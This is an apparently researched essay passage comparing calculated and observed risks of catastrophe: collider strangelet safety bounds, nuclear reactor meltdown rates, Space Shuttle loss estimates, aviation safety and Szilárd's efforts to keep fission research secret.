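A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. The larger strangelet might then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus, and so on until it had converted the whole Earth. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an ordinary atom.

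Busza and his co-authors thought all four conditions unlikely. The third is especially hard to meet because strangelets would be cold and heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot, so making a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One model with generous assumptions about strangelet production gave a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that the collider would ever produce a typical dangerous strangelet.

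They did not want to rely on theory alone, so they used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. In that time, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei have hit other iron nuclei on its surface at high enough energies. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If the collider were likely to make even one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10¹⁷ on the Moon. The Moon's survival is evidence that the collider is unlikely to make one.

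This argument has a gap. The two beams in a collider meet head on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly and come to rest in the surrounding matter. A strangelet formed when a cosmic ray hits a stationary target might move so fast that it would break up before it stopped. Busza and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that only about one in a million would survive on the Moon. How strong the argument remains depends on which natural collisions are a fair substitute for those at RHIC.

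| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe in ten years | Average deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Very heavy nuclei with iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron with iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei with iron, RHIC energy | 1 | No useful limit |

The death figures are based on a world population of six billion. Busza and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. But the collisions most like those at RHIC gave no assurance of safety, and the researchers acknowledged that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit.

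Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to close the gap in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Such collisions are rare, but they could produce slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas that forms new stars. A star containing a strangelet would eventually be destroyed in something like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues used this rate to derive an upper bound on the risk of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year that RHIC ran.

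Busza and colleagues found a weakness in this argument too. A strangelet that lived for a fraction of a second could reach solid matter at the collider and start growing, but one formed in space would decay long before it reached a star. They considered this scenario highly contrived. Dar and colleagues also warned that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for ALICE, a similar experiment planned at CERN, if strangelets formed only at its higher energy. That would raise the bound to about one in 10,000 a year, and they advised further work before relying on it.

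### How small is small enough?

An upper bound of one in 100,000 means only that observations can't exclude a risk of that size, and the true risk may be zero. Kent accepted this and did not dispute the theoretical arguments for safety, but he objected to physicists who presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own. He argued that the right test is whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as large as the bound.

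In their first version, Busza and colleagues had obtained weaker bounds, including one of about one in 10,000, and said that these left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and he suspected a mathematical confusion. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's survival would be astronomically unlikely, so its survival is strong evidence against a risk that large, which sounds very reassuring. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the Moon could still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that small.

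After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues refined the calculation, removed the reassuring phrase and wrote that they did "not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". They now relied mainly on theory. Kent considered the revision an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the government had authorised the experiment partly because of the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again or publicise the change. In 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original, and the version dated 28 September 1999 was still on the site in 2024.

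Dar and colleagues described their result as "a safe and stringent upper bound" and said that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the annual risk equalled their bound, the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time. Over the experiment's planned ten years, the bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸, equivalent to 120 deaths on average. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the probability by the world's population is a standard first step in risk analysis, though Alvaro De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd".

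Kent derived a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the annual risk of an accident that would kill about five people at one in a million. Allowing the same average number of deaths from a disaster that kills six billion people gives a limit of (10⁻⁶ × 5) / (6 × 10⁹), or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then included future people. If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, destroying the Earth would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

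Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent replied that a company could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

AI Impacts also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in the debate about artificial intelligence that he might accept a much higher risk, up to 2%, in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions.

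| Standard | Chance of destroying humanity | Deaths on average |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for AI | 2 × 10⁻² | 160 million |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,000 |
| Dar and colleagues' bound for RHIC, which they called safe | 2 × 10⁻⁸ in ten years | 120 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ a year | 6 a year |
| Kent, counting people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000006 a year |
| Kent, counting future people | 10⁻²² a year | 0.00001 a year |

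The highest and lowest limits on acceptable risk differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁹, even though the people who set them agreed that extinction would be terrible. Part of the difference comes from the benefits they considered. Compton was weighing the danger against losing a war, and Kent conceded that new physics might one day save many lives. For that reason, a scientist could reasonably accept more risk than Kent's limits allow, but would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking. Brookhaven's physicists had instead argued that the risk was negligible.

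### When the calculation may be wrong

All these limits assume that somebody can calculate the risk reliably. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

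Suppose that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound for RHIC. Even if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

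The RHIC safety case contained an error. It relied too heavily on the Earth's past survival as evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common, people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, so the error had not led anyone to overlook a large danger.

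That outcome points to the hardest part of the formula to estimate, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The overall risk depends heavily on that chance, even with the stated risk fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw fixed at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About one in 500 million |
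| One in a billion | One in a billion |

A flawed argument for safety leaves the reader with whatever risk seemed reasonable without it, and is not itself evidence of danger. For strangelets, that risk might be quite low, because a catastrophe would require four unlikely conditions. If each had an independent 10% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 1 in 10,000. However, an error in the underlying theory could make the estimates for several conditions wrong at once.

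Ord and colleagues applied the formula to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was about to start up in 2008. If society would accept at most 1,000 deaths on average, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that it was that low and called for further study before the machine started. A physicist may think 0.15% is too high an estimate for a disaster that no accepted theory predicts. More precise calculations within the same theory can't settle this disagreement.

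CERN had already updated its safety case in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which confirmed an earlier finding of no danger. The review argued that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying stars or planets. Measurements by then available from RHIC also made strangelets at the LHC look even less likely.

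Public concern about the LHC was mostly about black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with a series of arguments, each needed only if the ones before it fail. They first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and evidence from cosmic rays would already show that such charged black holes are harmless. If it lost its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

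Three independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, would all fail only once in a billion cases. Real arguments share assumptions, as Kent pointed out about RHIC, so the gain is smaller, but it can still be large. A lower risk estimate from a single argument adds little assurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in any human calculation is vastly greater than that.

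Ord and colleagues also applied their formula to their own argument. They supposed a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The risk in their example would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the stated figure. Kent, in a paper about other people's carelessness with risk, mistakenly doubled one of Busza's bounds and did not correct the error until 2015, twelve years later.

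### Who checked and who decided

Physicists inside the Manhattan Project raised the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and helped decide to go ahead. Because of wartime secrecy, the public, which shared the risk, learned of it only many years later.

At RHIC the public knew beforehand, but mainly because a magazine had printed a reader's letter. Marburger chose the four reviewers, one of whom, Wilczek, had already given his opinion in print. The US Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory, helped to fund the research of all four. The second opinion came from physicists at CERN. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that CERN could have benefited from a delay at its American rival, which gave them some reason to look for problems. But CERN was planning similar collisions, so they also had a reason not to find any. Four of the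 five people who wrote the LHC review worked at CERN.

These ties don't show that anyone was dishonest, and few people outside particle physics could have done the work. But some of the most important contributions came from special effort by people outside the official reviews. Kent got the wording of the RHIC report changed, and Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in its argument.

Kent proposed that society agree on acceptable limits in advance and that experts with no stake in an experiment help judge it. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended that one group make the case for safety while another plays devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues gave similar advice.

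None of these reviews made anyone give up an experiment. Busza and his colleagues finished their first report about two months after Marburger asked for it, and saw no reason to delay the collider. The cases are good evidence that scientists will examine a danger to everyone when doing so takes little time and effort, at least once somebody has raised the alarm. They are much weaker evidence that scientists would stop if they found the risk too high, although biologists did pause some genetic experiments in 1974 when they could not calculate the risk. Compton said that he would have stopped, but he never calculated a risk high enough to make him do so.

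## Predicted accident rates and the accident record

The calculated risk of a one-off experiment is hard to check, because a harmless result is almost as likely if the risk was one in a thousand as if it was one in a trillion. Power stations, spacecraft and airliners run for decades, so they build up an accident record. The people responsible for reactors and the Space Shuttle also estimated the risk, and anyone can now compare their estimates with what happened.

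### Building an accident rate from parts

Engineers can't count accidents that have never happened, so they estimate how often such accidents will occur from the failure rates of parts and people. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, was first used at full scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). By then, American power reactors of the kind studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and none of their cores had melted.

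The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens next, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity once every ten years and then needs at least one of two diesel generators to keep its core cool. Each generator fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a melted core is

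0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that one power cut in 1,000 comes from a flood that also disables both generators. This adds 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, so the total risk is 11 times the first estimate. Adding a third generator would then cut the total risk by only 9%, because the flood would disable all three, whereas without floods it would cut the risk by a factor of 100.

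When a single cause disables several components at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The physicist Suvrat Raju gives an example in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan. If each generator had had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing together would have been about one in 100 billion.

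### The Rasmussen report

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then oversaw American nuclear power, made the first official estimate of the risk by polling experts. It put the chance of a worst-case accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1966 General Electric reached the same figure by assuming that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years and multiplying those odds to get the chance that all three would fail together.

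The 1975 study, known as the Rasmussen report, was much more careful. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people on it for three years. Their main estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which meant a one-in-200 chance each year for the 100 American reactors expected by about 1980. They also calculated that an accident at those plants was no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteorite was. They conceded that they couldn't prove they had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that mattered.

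In a later history of the subject, the NRC acknowledged that some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and that the report's summary had presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had lowered the figure by dealing poorly with common causes of failure and raised it by giving operators no credit for improvising. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety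 systems at once, and the operators had found other ways to keep the reactor cool.

In January 1979, the NRC accepted the criticism and withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable, though it still supported wider use of the method (NRC 1979).

Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania because of equipment failures, poor design and human error. Rasmussen's team had identified human error and small coolant leaks as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. In this case, the risk analysis had been useful, but the regulator had been slow to act on it.

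The industry thought Rasmussen had been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on studies by the electricity companies' research institute, concluded that his estimate of how often cores would melt was probably about 12 times too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four. Even in that worst case, cores would melt less than once in 5,000 reactor-years.

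### Counting core melts

The observed accident rate depends on what one counts. Raju lists eight power reactors that suffered significant melting in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count only four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. They treat the three melted reactors at Fukushima as one accident. They leave out two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, but include one in Scotland in 1967. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are on both lists.

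Poor public records are one reason for the disagreement. Raju found that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive list of past core damage. The agency's members must report the more serious incidents, but Rose and Sweeting note that these reports remain public for only 12 months.

According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, power reactors had accumulated more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021. None has melted down since Fukushima, so the average meltdown rate has been falling.

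| Accidents counted | Number | Rate in the original count | Rate to the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Rose and Sweeting, Fukushima as one | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Raju, pressurised- and boiling-water reactors only, Fukushima reactors separately | 5 | At least 1 in 3,049 | At least 1 in 3,800 |
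| The same, Fukushima as one | 3 | At least 1 in 5,082 | At least 1 in 6,300 |

Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately gives the better average accident rate, because all three contributed to the total of reactor-years. But a statistical test should treat them as one piece of evidence, because a single tsunami struck them all and their accidents were not independent.

The last two rows matter because Rasmussen's team studied only pressurised- and boiling-water reactors. Chernobyl used a different, Soviet design, and the Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled. The true rates in these rows must be higher than the table shows, because the calculation divides the accidents by the reactor-years of all designs.

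All these rates are roughly 3 to 10 times higher than one in 20,000, but with so few accidents, chance could explain part of the gap. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, which just excludes Rasmussen's figure. If that figure were right for water-cooled reactors of the types he studied, the chance of at least three separate accidents by the end of 2012 would have been at most 4%. Leaving out Greifswald reduces the count to two accidents, and the chance of at least two would have been at most 18%. The United States had one melt in about 3,700 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one there would have been 17%. The Rasmussen report's figure was therefore probably too low, but by much less than a simple comparison with the world average suggests.

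### Lessons and new designs

Many people in the industry reply that the historical average is a poor guide to the risk from reactors running today. Visualizing Energy makes this argument about its own, broader count of ten core-damage events. Most happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors, and operators have learned a great deal since. It cites estimates from the early 2000s of one event per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years, and a fivefold fall in the American rate between 1992 and 2005. No American power reactor melted down in that period, so the fivefold fall must be in the calculated risk, and it can't be used to check the calculations independently.

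Smaller accidents are common enough to check predicted rates against. Using a list of 99 accidents, Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly chance of an accident at a reactor fell from one in 100 in 1963 to one in 250 in 2010. Using a shorter list of 16, they found no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) reports that accidents have become less frequent but more severe. It estimates that, with 388 reactors running, there is a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

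In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) estimate a larger increase in accident risk after Fukushima when they use a model that lets the risk change over time than when they use models that assume a constant rate.

Manufacturers claim far lower rates for new designs. The French company Areva calculated one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR, and the American company Westinghouse one in 2 million for its AP1000. Indian officials gave one in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Given the accidents so far, Raju calculated a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate has been as low as one in 10 million. He found that the conclusion held even if safety had improved exponentially over time.

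That result rules out such a rate for the world's past reactors, though Rasmussen never claimed one for them. It doesn't rule out that rate for a new design with better protection, but it is a reason to distrust anyone who offers the calculation as proof. Experience can't confirm the manufacturers' figures either. To be 95% confident that core melts happen less than once in a million reactor-years, the world would need about 3 million reactor-years without one, which would take a fleet of 450 reactors more than 6,000 years.

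In a later study of five American plants, the NRC advised caution about any calculated rate below one in 100,000, because analysts may have left something out. Experience had already revealed new ways to recover, and common causes and links between systems that Rasmussen's team had understood less well. Probabilistic risk assessment doesn't always produce reassuring results, though. Rose and Sweeting report that the rates calculated in this study and a German one ranged from one in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 2,900. The highest of these is close to the observed rate.

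### How many people the accidents killed

A reactor core can melt without killing anyone. Rasmussen's team expected the most likely kind of melt to cause less than one death, and most scientists think the health effects of Three Mile Island were extremely small. At Chernobyl, the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed 30 workers, and the fallout had caused about 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer by 2015. The Japanese government has attributed one death from the Fukushima accident to radiation, but more than 2,200 evacuees died of stress, exhaustion and other effects of the evacuation.

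These figures, which Visualizing Energy collects, allow a rough estimate of deaths per unit of electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 80% of capacity produces about 7 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Many reactors have been smaller. If the average reactor produced half as much, the world's reactors would have produced about 66,500 TWh by the end of 2021, with one accident death for every 30 TWh. Most patients with those thyroid cancers survive, but if all of the cancers had been fatal, there would have been one death for every 9 TWh.

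A coal plant with the output of a large reactor would have to cause less than one death a year to match even the second figure, but air pollution from a coal plant that size causes many times more. Wind and solar power also cause very few deaths, so the comparison favours nuclear power mainly over fossil fuels. The estimate leaves out uranium mining and the other cancers from Chernobyl, whose number is disputed.

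Predictions of the worst case were less accurate. The Rasmussen report put the largest possible property damage at about $14 billion, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. Fukushima had cost $166 billion by 2015, more than twice the report's figure after adjusting for inflation, though this covered several reactors. The report also modelled evacuation as protecting people, but at Fukushima it led to nearly all the deaths.

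### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle provides a cleaner test because people in one programme made very different predictions about the same machine. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the break-up of Challenger in January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while management put it at one in 100,000. At management's rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

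NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one in every 68 flights. If management's estimate of one loss in 100,000 flights had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million. If the engineers' estimate of one in 100 had been right, the chance would have been 39%.

The manufacturer's engineers were less realistic, estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the main engines alone. NASA's own engineers estimated one in 300, and an independent consultant estimated one or two in 100.

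Managers could have estimated the Shuttle's risk better by looking at other rockets. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets on each flight, and a safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 such rockets had failed, or about 4%. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate for a mature design below one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

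The shuttle had also had near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had failed in a way nobody understood.

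The Shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident, and officials took this record as evidence of safety. A vehicle with a one-in-100 chance of disaster per flight would survive 24 flights 79% of the time. The record was therefore quite good evidence against a risk of one in ten, but almost useless for distinguishing one in 100 from one in 100,000.

NASA's managers had nothing to gain from losing a Shuttle. Feynman suggested that they may have exaggerated its reliability to keep government money coming, or that they may have sincerely believed their own figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He found much better practice among the programme's flight software team, where an independent group tested the code for errors and everyone treated an error found late as serious. But managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they were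 expensive and found few errors.

### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that people can bring a dangerous technology under control. Flying has been getting safer for decades. The IATA (2026) safety report, from the main trade association of the world's airlines, gives one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The year 2025 was worse than the recent average, with 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight of the accidents were fatal, and 394 people died on board. Two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of those deaths.

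Part of the explanation is the number of flights. Investigators soon notice a fault that causes an accident once in a million flights, because it causes about 39 accidents a year. Worldwide, a fault that melts a reactor core once in 20,000 reactor-years will do so only about once in 44 years.

Most failures in aviation are also survivable. In 2025, 43 of the 51 accidents killed nobody, and the rest of the industry can learn from even a terrible crash. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires states to investigate accidents and report their findings. Pilots and airlines also report incidents that harmed nobody. IATA pools such reports, and they showed that false satellite-navigation signals, which can mislead an aircraft about its position, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Airlines could therefore start working on that danger without waiting for a crash. NASA officials,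 by contrast, had treated the eroded seals as a reason for confidence.

The treaty does not work perfectly. An accident report is a public good, because one country pays for the investigation and airlines everywhere can use the lessons. States produce too few of these reports, as Olson's theory would predict. For accidents in 2019–2023, they completed only 63% of reports as the treaty requires, and only 19% in Africa, which has the highest accident rate. The former Soviet countries completed the largest share, 81%, yet have the second-highest accident rate, so completing reports is not enough to prevent accidents. In 2025, airlines outside IATA had more than four times the accident rate of IATA members, although members may also be richer and fly newer aircraft.

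In aviation, law and commerce give companies strong reasons to reduce risk, beyond concern for the common good. An airline that has a crash loses an expensive aircraft and frightens its customers, and regulators can ground it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how aviation authorities require detailed records of how companies write flight software, so that outsiders can audit it.

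Learning by trial and error also harms people. Cars once had no seat belts, and early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, which is broadly optimistic about technology, calls learning from disasters a reliable path to safety but acknowledges that people had to die first. Testing before use has since become more common. If a danger could kill everyone the first time, people would have to rely entirely on testing and calculation.

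### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they combine complex interactions with tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, small failures combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to correct a mistake, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow thought that accidents were a normal, if rare, result of its design.

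He thought adding safety devices might not help, because each device creates new interactions and may tempt managers to run the system harder. He also doubted that any organisation could both give people on the spot the freedom to improvise, which unforeseen interactions require, and impose the strict central rules that tight coupling requires. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

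The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found leaders who put safety first, constant training and people who checked one another's work. Authority also shifted with the situation. Although a carrier runs on strict rank, a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing. These high-reliability organisations seemed to combine central control with local discretion, which Perrow had thought impossible.

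Both theories are hard to test. Perrow did not say how often a normal accident should happen, so a long safe period can't refute him. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and watched them for a few years, which reveals little about rare disasters. A reactor with a one-in-2,000 chance of melting down each year has a 98% chance of running for 40 years without a meltdown, and would look highly reliable throughout.

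Airliners are complex and give their crews little time to react, yet accidents have become much rarer, which counts against the bleakest reading of Perrow. Browns Ferry partly supports both theories, because one fire defeated several backups and the operators then saved the plant by improvising. Challenger and Fukushima fit neither theory neatly. Earlier shuttle flights had revealed the weakness in Challenger's seals, and tsunamis were a known hazard in Japan. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's governance of nuclear power before 2011. Explaining such failures by Perrow's theory would excuse them too easily, since better organisations could have prevented them.

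The high-reliability findings are also easier to apply where people get regular practice. Carrier crews land aircraft day after day and quickly find out when they have made a mistake. Reactor operators have to practise for a meltdown on a simulator, which can present only the accidents somebody has already imagined.

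## Cases in which people acted before harm occurred

A few people have foreseen a disaster before anyone had built the technology that could cause it. These cases should support confidence that the common good will get risks calculated and mitigated, because someone noticed the danger in time. Whether they do depends on who acted, what they lost by acting, and whether events would have gone differently without them.

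### Szilárd and the secrecy of fission

In 1933 the physicist Leó Szilárd, who had recently fled from the Nazis to England, realised how the energy inside atomic nuclei might be released. If a neutron could make a nucleus emit two neutrons, each could set off another nucleus, and the reaction would keep growing. He patented this chain reaction in 1934. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts that the War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after Szilárd warned that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

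Szilárd had little evidence to offer. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and the reactions he had in mind would not have worked. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that Britain's leading physicists thought his scheme unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and found secrecy foreign to science. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

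News of fission reached Szilárd in New York in January 1939. Physicists did not yet know whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

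Two months later the plan almost succeeded. German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay papers reporting that each fission released about two neutrons. Szilárd and his friends won over other American laboratories, the editor of the main American physics journal and prominent British physicists. They still needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris to agree. It had already reported that fission releases neutrons, but not how many.

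Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact. His group might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power if rivals published first. The group thought that a bomb was many years away, that copies of secret papers would leak, and that the proposal came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. A mistaken American press release had led them to believe that the important results were already public. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

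This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because one laboratory was enough to defeat the plan. Most of Joliot's reasons were sensible, though, given what he knew.

Szilárd kept trying in 1940, when he withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to delay a paper that suggested a route to plutonium. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. When Szilárd asked him to keep this secret too, Fermi lost his temper but agreed after a senior colleague intervened. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

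The American government left secrecy to the physicists. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative to propose that a committee screen papers on fission. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published on the subject. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The drawback for physicists was mostly delayed recognition, although Leo Szilárd thought that young scientists who gave up publications should get extra pay.

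Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, later examined whether these efforts had helped, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. It is unclear whether Szilárd meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, but it achieved neither. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project somewhat. This may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for several unrelated reasons. Weart, however, thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

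Szilárd was trying to mitigate the danger of a German bomb. He and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939 that nuclear weapons were feasible, though Grace found that the committee Roosevelt then set up does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether people can prevent a dangerous technology altogether, but it does show how much persuasion even a limited secrecy agreement required among people who nearly all feared Hitler.

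### Recombinant DNA

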